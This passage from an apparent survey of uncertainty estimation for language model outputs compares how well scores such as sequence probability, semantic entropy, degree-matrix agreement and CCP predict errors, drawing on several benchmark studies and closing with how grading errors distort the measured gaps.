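Sequence probability tied for the highest PRR on the shortest outputs, at 0.71, but fell to 0.26 on the longest. The degree-matrix score, which measures how far the sampled answers imply one another, stayed between 0.56 and 0.78, and had or shared the highest PRR in every length group from 7 to 210 characters. Eccentricity, which uses the same comparisons between answers, was slightly ahead on the longest outputs, at 0.64.

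The shrinking product of token probabilities cannot fully explain the fall, because perplexity corrects for length and also ended at 0.26. Wording is a more likely cause, since a long text has many acceptable phrasings. CCP, which ignores alternatives that don't affect the claim, did somewhat better on the longest outputs, at 0.36.

On the longest outputs, sampled entropy, which doesn't compare the content of the answers, reached only 0.33. Word overlap between samples reached 0.57, compared with 0.44 for semantic entropy, even though it doesn't account for meaning. Most of the benefit on long outputs therefore seems to come from comparing the samples, and a simple comparison captures much of it.

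Vashurin and colleagues describe SAR, which combines probability with agreement, as the most robust score across lengths. In their results, however, the degree matrix had a higher PRR than SAR in six of the seven groups and was only 0.03 behind in the other.

The groups in the table differ in task as well as length. The shortest outputs are probably mostly letters from the multiple-choice exam, while the longest include most of the worked maths solutions. A score can also do well on the pooled data by separating easy datasets from hard ones, which would not help an operator who runs only one kind of task.

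### Differences between tasks in the same benchmark

The results for individual datasets support part of this pattern. On the multiple-choice exam, sequence probability was the best score for Stable LM and the second best for Mistral, and the sampling scores did much worse. Repeated sampling adds little there because the model can only choose among a few options, and its probabilities already show how confident it is in each. On trivia and passage questions, the sampling scores generally did well.

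On the maths problems, CCP was the best score for Mistral, and a hybrid of hidden-state density and token probability was best for Stable LM. Sequence probability did much worse than the top scores for both models.

On news summaries, the sampling scores did best, and most of the probability-based scores were close to random or worse. Conditional pointwise mutual information, one of the weaker scores elsewhere, did far better than all the others when summaries were graded by word overlap with a reference summary. Vashurin and colleagues suspect that this result reflects the limits of word overlap as a measure of quality.

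The best uncertainty score for translation also depended on the quality metric. With COMET, a trained metric for translation quality, SAR led for Stable LM and simple probability scores led for Mistral. With AlignScore, scores based on natural language inference (NLI) led for both models. AlignScore may be biased towards those scores because, like NLI, it assesses whether one text supports another.

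### When asking the model helps

P(True), the model's check of its own answer, did worse than random rejection at every length. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that the models were too small to recognise gaps in their own knowledge.

Later results show that size can't be the only reason. In June 2026, Ou and colleagues compared 21 scores on models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families and on the much larger DeepSeek-V3. They reported AUROC instead of PRR. The table shows the AUROC of three of the scores on TriviaQA when the models answered without reasoning first.

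| Model | Sequence probability | Degree matrix | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.676 | 0.699 | 0.650 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.847 | 0.757 | 0.858 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.618 | 0.814 | 0.523 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.597 | 0.836 | 0.487 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | not tested | 0.573 | not tested |

On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, P(True) had the highest AUROC of all 16 scores in this test, although the model is a third the size of Stable LM 2 12B. On the Llama model of similar size, P(True) did no better than chance. Its performance therefore depends on the model's family and training as well as its size.

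Whether a self-check works also depends on the type of question. Vashurin and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of their two models, along with GPT-4o-mini, using only the text of the replies. On trivia and passage questions, agreement between samples worked much better than asking the models for their confidence. The order reversed on the multiple-choice exam, where most ways of asking GPT-4o-mini for its confidence beat the sampling scores.

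### Agreement is not always the best signal

Ou and colleagues conclude that the degree matrix and the closely related Laplacian eigenvalue score are the best overall. Their ranking averages seven metrics across the Qwen3 and Llama models, but three of the metrics measure calibration, which doesn't determine how well a score orders outputs. On TriviaQA, the degree matrix was far ahead of sequence probability on both Llama models but 0.09 behind it on the larger Qwen3 model, so the result does not support choosing agreement scores for every model.

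The agreement scores were weak on DeepSeek-V3, the strongest model in the comparison. An AUROC of 0.573 corresponds to a PRR of only 0.15 on the replacement curve, since PRR = 2 × AUROC − 1. The scores were probably weak because the model usually gave the same answer in every sample, whether it was right or wrong. Counting the different meanings among the samples gave almost the same AUROC, 0.572, as would happen if most questions produced only one meaning.

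The best score for DeepSeek-V3 on TriviaQA was BSDetector, which combines agreement between samples with the model's evaluation of its own answer, but its AUROC was only 0.582. On school maths problems, BSDetector reached 0.810, compared with 0.685 for the degree matrix. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, the degree matrix had an AUROC of 0.415, below the chance level of 0.5. With so few tasks, the standard error is about 0.05, so the true value could be close to chance.

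Agreement scores worked better on maths when the model reasoned before answering. When the smallest Qwen3 model answered directly, it solved roughly 2% of the problems, and the degree matrix had an AUROC of 0.457. With written reasoning, it solved about 70%, and the AUROC rose to 0.884. BSDetector reached 0.927, which corresponds to a PRR of 0.85 on the replacement curve. Sequence probability improved less, to 0.708.

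Ou and colleagues suggest that the written steps provide more material to compare. Another possible explanation is that correct reasoning tends to lead to the same answer each time, while mistakes lead to different ones. On programming tasks, however, the ranking metrics got about 2% worse with reasoning, on average across the small models and all scores.

### Detecting hallucinations

Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 scores against specific kinds of hallucination, meaning content that the expected evidence does not support. They used Mistral 7B and two Llama 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The four tasks were:

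- **Short answers:** factual questions based on Wikipedia pages. An answer is right or wrong.
- **Long answers:** encyclopaedic texts. The grade rewards both the share of claims that Wikipedia supports and the number of supported claims.
- **Faithfulness:** summaries and other texts based on supplied material. A response fails if human annotators found any unsupported passage, even if its content is true.
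- **False premises:** questions about things that do not exist. A response passes if the model refuses to accept the premise.

The table gives the PRR averaged over the three models, counting all rejection rates.

| Score | Short answers | Long answers | Faithfulness | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| CCP | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| CoCoA with sequence probability | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
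| Semantic density | 0.45 | 0.17 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| Degree matrix, entailment | 0.43 | 0.15 | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| Degree matrix, contradiction | 0.33 | 0.29 | −0.27 | −0.04 |
| AttentionScore | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Number of tokens | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| P(True) | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.06 | −0.07 |

Semantic density was the best score on short answers, and the degree matrix did almost as well. Semantic density measures how closely the sampled answers agree in meaning with the released one, giving more weight to probable samples. Both scores were slightly worse than random on the last two tasks, so a good result on trivia is no evidence that a score will detect unfaithful summaries.

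Most of the released answers can be wrong even when the PRR is fairly high. Excluding refusals, Mistral answered only about 14% of the short questions correctly. The Laplacian eigenvalue score had a PRR of 0.57 on these answers. By the formulas given earlier, this raised average accuracy over all coverages to about 29%. Even the oracle reached only 41%, because so few of the answers were correct.

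On long answers, contradictions between samples were a better signal than one sample failing to imply another. The LM-Polygraph results showed the opposite. On the longest outputs, the degree matrix had a PRR of 0.63 with entailment and 0.20 with contradiction. The type of text may explain the difference. Two good translations of a sentence should imply each other, but two accurate articles can cover different facts, so only a contradiction between them suggests an error.

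No score did well on long answers. Agnimo and colleagues also tried AlignScore with access to the source Wikipedia page. It reached a PRR of 0.32, little better than the 0.29 of the best uncertainty scores, which have no such access. The low PRRs may be partly due to the grade, which penalises an accurate answer if it contains too few facts.

On faithfulness, the number of tokens had the highest PRR, at 0.40. Longer responses have more room for an unsupported passage, and one such passage is enough to fail the whole response. For the larger Llama model, the failure rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest. Among responses of similar length, the token count was almost useless, with an average AUROC between 0.54 and 0.57, so rejecting by length would mostly mean withholding long responses.

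AttentionScore, which came second on faithfulness and first on false premises, may also partly measure length. It is a sum over the request and the response, and it is higher when tokens give little attention weight to themselves. Its rankings correlated at 0.61 with those of the token count. But on the larger Llama model, it still separated good from bad among the longest fifth of responses, with an AUROC of 0.77.

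The averages also combine different results across models. CCP had a PRR of 0.56 on faithfulness with Mistral but averaged only about 0.11 on the two Llama models.

### Scoring single claims

In long texts, an operator may prefer to remove doubtful claims and keep the rest. Vashurin and colleagues tested this by having models write biographies of 100 famous people in each language. GPT-4 split the texts into claims and judged whether each was supported. On a sample checked by hand, its judgements matched human labels for 98% of English claims and 89% of claims in each other language. The table gives the AUROC of three scores.

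| Language and model | Unsupported claims | CCP | Sequence probability | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Mistral 7B | 20.5% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| English, Jais 13B | 16.7% | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Arabic, Jais 13B | 17.4% | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Russian, Vikhr 7B | 58.6% | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Chinese, Yi 6B | 20.0% | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

CCP was best in the first four rows and tied with P(True) in Chinese. Its AUROC corresponds to a PRR between 0.22 and 0.48 on the replacement curve, so even in English it achieved less than half of the oracle's gain. The differences between languages may come from the models, since only Jais generated text in two of the languages. For Jais, CCP did better in Arabic than in English.

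CCP's advantage is consistent with its design, because a biography can continue with many different facts and CCP excludes uncertainty about which one comes next. Most sampling scores do not work for individual claims, because another sample may not mention the same claim.

### Diffusion models, function calls and automated design

A diffusion language model starts with a row of masked tokens and fills in many of them at each step. It does not write from left to right, so it has no direct equivalent of sequence probability. It is also built for speed, and drawing several complete samples would lose much of that speed.

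Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, use the intermediate steps instead of extra samples. At each step they take the model's most likely complete text and compare it with the final output. The score is

trajectory dissimilarity = (1/T) Σ D(text at step t, final output)

where T is the number of steps and D is the difference in meaning. A model that settles on its answer early gets a low score. One version gives more weight to early differences, so an answer that settles slowly gets a higher score.

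Their main method, D-CoCoA, multiplies this kind of dissimilarity by an estimate of how unlikely the output is. They make this estimate by masking random parts of the finished text and measuring how well the model restores them. On eight datasets and four models, the method performed nearly as well as the strongest sampling scores with up to 100 times less extra computation. This saving is specific to diffusion models, since ordinary language models do not produce a series of complete drafts.

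Vazhentsev and colleagues also prove that average trajectory dissimilarity cannot exceed the model's training loss, assuming perfect calibration and a perfect measure of meaning. This bound applies to an average over real texts from the training distribution. It does not show that wrong outputs score higher than right ones, so the case for using the score to reject outputs depends on the experiments.

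In another 2026 study, Ye and colleagues tested average uncertainty per token on function calls, and the AUROC they found on each task corresponds to a PRR of 0.48 on the replacement curve. Seleznyov and colleagues, also in 2026, used evolutionary search to design new scores automatically. Sequence probability already did well in their tests and takes almost no extra computation, so it is a strong baseline for newly designed scores.

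### What holds across studies

The probability of the text a model wrote is usually more informative than the entropy of its token distributions. Malinin and Gales found this on all five of their test sets. In the LM-Polygraph results, sequence probability beat mean token entropy at every length. Agnimo and colleagues found the same on three of their four tasks, but both scores were weak on the fourth, which had long answers.

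Scores based on hidden-state density consistently performed poorly. In tests by Agnimo and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance was among the five worst scores in 10 of 12 combinations of task and model. Most density scores also did badly in LM-Polygraph. A hallucinated answer comes from the same model as a correct one, so its hidden states need not be unusual.

The order of the better scores is much less stable. Agnimo and colleagues measured how similar this order was across settings, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across tasks with the same model, the average correlation was only 0.09 to 0.13. Across models on the same task, it was 0.66 for short answers and 0.71 for long ones, but only 0.34 for faithfulness and 0.30 for false premises.

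An operator should therefore test scores on the intended task before choosing one, and test them again for each new model. All three models in that study are similar in age and size, and Ou and colleagues found on TriviaQA that the best score can change between model families even when the questions stay the same.

The evidence also comes mostly from small open models, usually with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The main exceptions are GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, both well behind the strongest systems of late 2026. The weak results for agreement on DeepSeek-V3 are a reason for caution about more capable models, which may repeat their remaining errors more consistently.

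The table below lists the best score for each kind of task. "Converted" marks PRRs calculated from AUROC using the identity for the replacement curve. The converted PRRs and those of Malinin and Gales are not directly comparable with the removal PRRs in the other rows.

| Task | Best score and PRR | Runner-up and PRR | Rejection rates counted | Extra work for the best score | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
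| Speech recognition | Log-probability per token, 0.66–0.72 | Token entropy or model disagreement, 0.61–0.69 | All, replacement | Running six models | Malinin and Gales |
| Translation, graded by BLEU | Log-probability per token, 0.39–0.46 | Model disagreement, 0.29–0.32 | All, replacement | Running ten models | Malinin and Gales |
| Outputs of 1–2 characters | Sequence probability and perplexity, 0.71 | TokenSAR, 0.70 | No limit in the definition | Almost none | Vashurin and colleagues |
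| Outputs of 211–1,000 characters | Eccentricity with entailment, 0.64 | Degree matrix with entailment, 0.63 | No limit in the definition | Several samples and comparisons | Vashurin and colleagues |
| Single claims in biographies | CCP, 0.22–0.48 | Varies by language, 0.22–0.30 | All, converted | NLI checks at each token | Vashurin and colleagues |
| Short factual answers | Semantic density, 0.45 | Degree matrix with entailment, 0.43 | All | Several samples and comparisons | Agnimo and colleagues |
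| Long factual answers | Agreement scores using contradiction, 0.29 | CoCoA with perplexity, 0.22 | All | Several samples and comparisons | Agnimo and colleagues |
| Faithfulness to supplied text | Number of tokens, 0.40 | AttentionScore, 0.39 | All | None | Agnimo and colleagues |
| Rejecting false premises | AttentionScore, 0.44 | Number of tokens and CCP, 0.41 | All | Reading the attention weights | Agnimo and colleagues |
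| Maths with written reasoning, smallest Qwen3 | BSDetector, 0.85 | SelfCheckGPT, which compares samples, 0.81 | All, converted | Several samples and a self-check | Ou and colleagues |
| Programming without written reasoning | Differs between models, 0.11–0.51 | Differs between models | All, converted | Depends on the score | Ou and colleagues |

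## When do uncertain-looking outputs turn out right and confident ones wrong?

An uncertainty score falls short of the oracle when it rates a right output as more uncertain than a wrong one. When several answers are valid, a model can spread its probability over them, so each one looks uncertain. A model can also make the same mistake every time with high probability, so the mistake looks certain. Both problems add to the ranking error, but a remedy for one may not help with the other.

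### Questions with several right answers

Suppose a user asks for an animal that lives in the desert, and a model assigns a probability of 0.1 to each of ten correct answers. If it assigns a probability of 0.3 to a wrong answer to another question, that answer looks more certain than any of the ten correct ones. In general, N equally likely answers have a probability of 1/N each, so −ln P rises from 0 for a single answer to ln N, even when all N answers are correct. Grouping the samples by meaning doesn't help, because "camel" and "scorpion" mean different things. The semantic entropy is also ln N, or 2.30 for ten answers.

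Goloburda and colleagues measured how much this matters with 539 sets of three related questions. They took questions with a list of correct answers, had GPT-5 rewrite each in three ways, and had people check and edit the results. The first version has a single right answer. The second accepts any item on the list, such as either of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third is ambiguous because it leaves out a necessary detail, for example by asking about the language of "that region" without naming it.

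They tested 16 scores on five models, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to GPT-4.1. The table gives the average PRR on single-answer questions, where missing knowledge is the only intended source of uncertainty, and how it changes on other sets. One of these sets contains only multiple-answer questions, and another mixes ambiguous questions with single-answer ones.

| Score | PRR, single answer | Change, several valid answers | Change, ambiguous questions mixed in | Change, all three kinds mixed |
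|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | −0.163 | −0.142 | −0.165 |
| Perplexity | 0.556 | −0.184 | −0.141 | −0.184 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | −0.188 | −0.148 | −0.192 |
| Sampled entropy | 0.587 | −0.162 | −0.149 | −0.161 |
| Sampled entropy, per token | 0.561 | −0.190 | −0.161 | −0.193 |
| Average dissimilarity to samples | 0.511 | −0.125 | −0.153 | −0.191 |
| Number of semantic sets | 0.448 | −0.146 | −0.112 | −0.140 |
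| Laplacian eigenvalues | 0.580 | −0.159 | −0.153 | −0.187 |
| Degree matrix | 0.555 | −0.160 | −0.183 | −0.218 |
| Eccentricity | 0.553 | −0.139 | −0.157 | −0.173 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | −0.161 | −0.145 | −0.164 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | −0.252 | −0.217 | −0.265 |
| CoCoA with sequence probability | 0.596 | −0.174 | −0.148 | −0.186 |
| CoCoA with perplexity | 0.580 | −0.187 | −0.149 | −0.197 |
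| CoCoA with token entropy | 0.605 | −0.192 | −0.152 | −0.205 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | −0.349 | −0.189 | −0.292 |

The average falls for every score, and semantic density, the best score on single-answer questions, has the largest drop except for stated confidence. Semantic density is higher when an answer agrees with the samples, so it is lower when the model can give alternative answers. With all three kinds of question mixed, the best scores are sampled entropy (0.426) and semantic entropy (0.425), and semantic density reaches only 0.379.

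When several answers are valid, the change in PRR varies widely between models. The PRR of sequence probability falls by 0.501 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and by 0.210 on GPT-4.1. These are the two strongest models, and they account for almost nine tenths of the average drop. The PRR falls by only 0.103 on Gemma 3 12B and 0.009 on the smaller Llama, and it rises by 0.010 on Qwen 2.5 14B. Several other scores improve on the smaller Llama and on Qwen.

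One plausible reason is that a model with few gaps in its knowledge has little uncertainty other than variety, so the scores mostly measure variety. But the evidence for GPT-4.1 is thin. It made only 28 mistakes on the single-answer questions and 44 on the multiple-answer ones, compared with 62 and 83 for Llama 3.3, so a few badly ranked errors could change GPT-4.1's PRR a lot.

Goloburda and colleagues did not test a remedy for this loss, but they cite a 2025 finding by Yang and colleagues that suggests what one would need. As the number of valid answers grows, the probability of the most likely one falls, while the total probability of all the valid answers stays about the same. A score based on the total would not penalise variety. However, computing it would require knowing which answers are valid, which is what the score is meant to predict.

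### Ambiguous questions

An ambiguous question can lead to a wrong answer that looks confident, because the model picks one interpretation and gives much the same answer in every sample. Uncertainty scores tended to be lower for these answers than for wrong answers to clear questions, although no answer could be right without more information.

The models almost never replied with a clarifying question. The smaller Llama did so for 3.5% of the ambiguous questions and the others for less than 1%. This doesn't prove that they failed to detect the ambiguity, because the prompt allowed them to give only the answer. But nearly every answer in this group counted as wrong, and a good score would have led to their rejection.

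The model's stated confidence was the best uncertainty score on the mix of clear and ambiguous questions for both Llama 3.3 and Qwen, with a PRR of about 0.53. For GPT-4.1, the PRR of stated confidence fell from 0.855 on the clear questions alone to 0.305 on the mix. GPT-4.1 therefore judged its knowledge well on clear questions but not on questions with a missing detail. Goloburda and colleagues recommend asking for the missing detail but do not test this.

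### Mistakes that every sample repeats

Even a clear question with a single answer can lead to a confident error. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson et al., 2026) plots semantic entropy for Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA. Many answers had an entropy of zero because all ten samples meant the same thing, and this group included both right and wrong answers. A threshold on semantic entropy can only keep or reject the whole group, so it can't bring the error rate below the group's own.

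Their remedy adds a trained predictor of correctness, a logistic regression on the model's hidden state. Like the request-level score P(IK), it estimates the chance of a right answer from the question alone, so it can give different scores to questions whose sampled answers agree equally well. A second logistic regression combines this estimate with an entropy score. For each model and dataset, they graded the answers to 1,000 questions and used 700 for training, 150 for setting thresholds and 150 for testing.

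The table gives the average gap to the oracle (E-AURC), first with semantic entropy alone and then with the predictor added. Lower is better.

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ, biomedical questions | MedicalQA, medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.045 → 0.055 | 0.163 → 0.184 | 0.210 → 0.236 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.094 → 0.046 | 0.210 → 0.202 | 0.248 → 0.243 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.170 → 0.138 | 0.152 → 0.148 | 0.208 → 0.144 |
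| Ministral 8B | 0.066 → 0.073 | 0.132 → 0.114 | 0.161 → 0.271 |

The predictor halved the gap for Qwen on TriviaQA, the case that motivated it. Given the model's accuracy of 52.3%, this corresponds to a rise in PRR from about 0.72 to 0.86. Across all 12 combinations, the gap shrank in seven and grew in five, and its average stayed at 0.155. The worst case was Ministral on MedicalQA, where the PRR fell from about 0.53 to 0.20.

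How the predictor was combined with entropy may explain some of these losses. Phillips and colleagues trained both regressions on the same 700 questions, so the combining regression was fitted to the predictor's estimates for answers the predictor had already learned from. Those estimates look better than its estimates for new questions, which can give the predictor too much weight. On MedicalQA, Ministral's predictor alone had a gap of 0.303, far worse than semantic entropy's 0.161, and the combination's gap was closer to the predictor's.

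The paper concludes that the combination generally improves the trade-off between errors and coverage. This holds better for scores that take less computation. Adding the predictor to the average log-probability per token reduced the average gap from 0.241 to 0.171 and improved nine of the 12 cases. Almost all of that gain came from the predictor, which had a gap of 0.175 by itself. Semantic entropy alone was slightly better at 0.155, but it needs ten extra samples for every question, while the predictor needs 700 graded answers once. With only 150 test questions per case, many of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

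### Reasoning that fixes the answer in advance

Written reasoning can make a wrong answer look certain. Suppose a model measures an object in a picture, reasons its way to "so the width is 3 inches", and then writes its final answer, "3". Because it has just written that conclusion, it gives "3" a probability close to 1, even if the true width is 2 inches. The probability reflects how well the answer matches the reasoning, so it can be high when the reasoning is wrong.

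In their tests on image questions, Welch and colleagues computed sequence probability from only the tokens of the final answer. The table gives the PRR of sequence probability and of agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one. It compares Qwen3-VL-8B without reasoning, the same model prompted to reason, and a version trained to reason.

| Task | Sequence probability: none / prompted / trained | Agreement: none / prompted / trained |
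|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet, naming breeds | 0.710 / 0.231 / 0.120 | 0.525 / 0.264 / 0.223 |
| OK-VQA, general knowledge | 0.525 / 0.241 / 0.110 | 0.436 / 0.478 / 0.502 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision, expert questions | 0.450 / 0.123 / 0.357 | 0.107 / 0.434 / 0.455 |
| MathVista, visual mathematics | 0.432 / 0.219 / 0.011 | 0.345 / 0.684 / 0.767 |

Sequence probability got worse at ranking answers on every task. On MathVista, the trained version answered 80.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version without reasoning, but its sequence probability ranked the answers almost at random. A Gemma model, an InternVL model and the larger Qwen3-VL showed the same general pattern.

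Confidence was higher when the reasoning mentioned the final answer more often, even among wrong answers. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length does not explain the loss. To test whether the mentions do, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 OK-VQA responses in which the answer appeared in the reasoning, masked each mention, and recomputed the probability of the same final answer. The PRR of sequence probability rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 it had without reasoning, which recovered about 94% of the loss. Masking the same number of random tokens recovered only 19%, so the effect comes mainly from the mentions.

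The masking test is strong evidence for the cause, but masking is less certain to work as a remedy. It works best when the answer is a distinctive word or phrase that a program can find. On MathVista, masking random tokens made the ranking worse, possibly because it removed steps needed for the calculation.

Agreement avoids the problem in a different way. The probability of an answer y to a question x is an average over all the reasoning r that the model might write:

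P(y | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

Sequence probability measures how likely the final answer is given a single piece of reasoning. If six of ten attempts conclude "3" and four conclude "2", each final answer may have a probability of 0.99 given its own reasoning. Agreement is measured across attempts that each reason from scratch, so it gives "3" a score of 0.6, which estimates the answer's probability averaged over the different ways the model might reason.

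With prompted reasoning, agreement recovered most of what sequence probability lost on OK-VQA and MMMU-Pro-Vision, and on MathVista it did far better than sequence probability had without reasoning. Agreement failed on the pet photographs, where its PRR halved. Naming a breed requires little reasoning, and a model that misreads a photograph may misread it the same way each time. Prompted reasoning also lowered accuracy on that task, from 79.3% to 76.2%, so the simplest remedy there would be to answer without prompted reasoning.

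Measuring agreement between samples also takes many tokens when models reason at length. On MathVista, the trained version averaged 1,373 tokens of reasoning for an answer of one or two tokens, so ten samples would take almost 14,000 tokens per question. Asking the model whether its answer is right takes less computation. On MathVista, this method reached a PRR of 0.557 with prompted reasoning but only 0.291 with the trained version.

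### Programs that look certain and never pass

The clearest reversal comes from code, where the programs two models were most certain about did worse than their average. Rathnasuriya and Yang tested four code-writing models on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that use many software libraries. CodeLlama's programs passed 6.5% of the time and QwenCoder's 8.2%, but none of the most certain 10% of either model's programs passed, whether ranked by average token probability or by entropy. For CodeLlama, none of the most certain 25% by token probability passed either.

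Chance cannot explain this. A random tenth of the programs would have contained about seven passing ones for CodeLlama and nine for QwenCoder, and a random quarter of CodeLlama's would have contained about 19. Both models were more certain when they failed. CodeLlama's average token probability was 0.956 for failing programs and 0.943 for passing ones. The gap was larger for the least certain tenth of the tokens in each program, at 0.730 for failing programs and 0.602 for passing ones, so the overall average was not masking a few very uncertain tokens in the failing programs.

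Rejection improved the same two models' results on MBPP+, the set of introductory tasks. QwenCoder's pass rate there rose from 65.9% to 80.0% when only the most certain quarter of its programs was kept. The reversal therefore depends on the tasks as well as the model. Token probability also varied much more among failing BigCodeBench programs than among passing ones. This could mean that some failures, such as repetitive or formulaic code, were extremely predictable, but Rathnasuriya and Yang do not examine what the most certain programs had in common.

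They tried three remedies, the first of which was calibration. They measured the result with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated chance of passing and the outcome, where lower is better. For CodeLlama on BigCodeBench, calibration cut the score from 0.856 to 0.061. But always estimating the pass rate p gives a score of p(1 − p), also about 0.061. Calibration had corrected the overall level of confidence but did little to distinguish programs that would pass from those that would fail. Across all models and both benchmarks, the best score after calibration was only 4.1% better than the constant estimate's score.

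Even reversing the ranking would have helped little. If an operator had known to reject the most certain quarter of CodeLlama's programs, the remaining 855 would have included all 75 that passed, and the pass rate would have risen from 6.5% to 8.8%. The same rule would have made results worse on MBPP+.

The researchers next tried drawing more samples. With up to 50 attempts at each of the 378 MBPP+ tasks, CodeLlama still failed on about 90 tasks, DeepSeek-Coder on about 57, and the other two models on 45 to 50 each. Extra attempts make it more likely that at least one program is right, but the operator still has to find it. Finally, the researchers told the models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise to write "I don't know", but the models generally kept writing programs. In the example shown, OpenCoder had to check whether a number is the difference of two squares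 and instead checked for a sum of two squares. The paper doesn't report how often the instruction failed.

Further training to follow instructions does not reliably solve the problem either. On MBPP+, it raised OpenCoder's average token probability on failing programs from 0.869 to 0.922, while the AUROC of that score stayed near chance. It also made DeepSeek-Coder more confident in its failing programs, but raised its AUROC from 0.439 to 0.565. A model can therefore become more confident in its mistakes while its confidence becomes better at distinguishing them from correct programs.

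Hidden states may contain information that token probabilities miss. In CodeLlama and QwenCoder, the hidden states for failing programs tended to spread over more directions than those for passing programs. Rathnasuriya and Yang present this finding as exploratory and do not turn it into a score. The finding fits the Qwen result on TriviaQA, where a predictor trained on hidden states separated answers that entropy could not.

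### Unfamiliar inputs

Researchers noticed confident failures on unfamiliar inputs well before the current generation of models. In 2020, Malinin and Gales gave French and German sentences to models trained to translate from English to German. The models often copied the input with high confidence. Each token of a copied sentence is easy to predict, so the sentence gets a high probability even though it isn't a translation.

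An entropy score computed from the five best candidate translations was worse than useless for spotting these inputs. A French sentence got a higher uncertainty score than an English one in only 21.7% of random pairs, and a German sentence did so in 34.9%. The remedy was to measure disagreement among the ten models in the group. For an output y of L tokens, the measure averages the following quantity over the models:

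(1/L) × ln [P(y | x) under the whole group / P(y | x) under one model]

This score is zero if all the models give the output the same probability, whether high or low. With it, the figures rose to 79.6% for French and 89.2% for German.

These percentages measure how well the score detects foreign text, which can differ from how well it rejects bad translations. When the input is already German, for instance, a copy is at least in the language the user wanted. Disagreement detected unfamiliar text well but, as the PRRs for translation showed, it predicted mistakes on familiar text less well than log-probability per token did.

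Ren and colleagues addressed this in 2022 by combining perplexity with a density score, the relative Mahalanobis distance of the output's hidden states. Their summariser was trained on BBC articles, and for CNN articles it sometimes produced only the sentence "All images are copyrighted". Yet perplexity was slightly lower for CNN and Daily Mail articles than for BBC ones, which indicates less uncertainty. The density score distinguished the BBC articles from the others in 95.8% of random pairs.

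To combine the scores, they ranked all outputs by perplexity and by distance, then added each output's two percentile ranks. They compared the result with human ratings of 400 summaries, 100 each from the BBC, CNN/Daily Mail, Reddit, and chat dialogues. The table gives Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Score | BBC summaries only | All four sources |
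|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Distance of the output | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both, by adding ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Adding the distance did not help on BBC articles alone. On the mixture, it raised the correlation from 0.300 to 0.415, and the combined score gave the highest average quality at almost every rejection rate. This improvement came largely from rejecting whole sources that the summariser handled badly. The gain was smaller for translation, from 0.286 to 0.361, where quality was graded automatically instead of by human raters.

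Both experiments used models trained for one task on a narrow collection of text, where it is fairly clear what counts as unfamiliar. A general-purpose language model has seen news, forum posts and many languages, so it is harder to choose which training examples to measure distance from. Density scores were among the weakest in later benchmarks on such models, but they should help more on unfamiliar inputs than on the standard tasks those benchmarks used. The combination is still a reasonable choice for a specialised model whose users may send it inputs it was not trained for.

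## How far can the measured gaps be trusted?

Researchers use the same grades to build the hindsight oracle and to evaluate the uncertainty score, so a grading error distorts both. If the correctness function marks a right answer as wrong, the oracle rejects that answer early and appears to improve quality, while keeping the answer counts against the uncertainty score.

Most of these grades come from programs. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that only six used human labels. Of the 61 that used an automated grader, 14 checked it against human judgement.

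### Random grading errors

Suppose first that the grader's mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty score. Let α be the share of wrong outputs among those graded right, and β the share of right outputs among those graded wrong. AUROC compares a random output from each group. If A is the true AUROC, there are four cases:

| Output graded right is really | Output graded wrong is really | Probability | Chance that the first has lower uncertainty |
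|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | (1 − α)(1 − β) | A |
| right | right | (1 − α)β | 0.5 |
| wrong | wrong | α(1 − β) | 0.5 |
| wrong | right | αβ | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the rows gives

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − α − β)(A − 0.5)

The distance from 0.5 shrinks to 1 − α − β times its original size. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved this for classifiers in general.

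*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula for the measured AUROC, AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p, where AUROC is the true value and p is the chance that the grader flips a grade. This is the case α = β = p, which requires right and wrong outputs to be equally common. With p = 0.1, an uncertainty score that ranks outputs perfectly would have a measured AUROC of 0.90.

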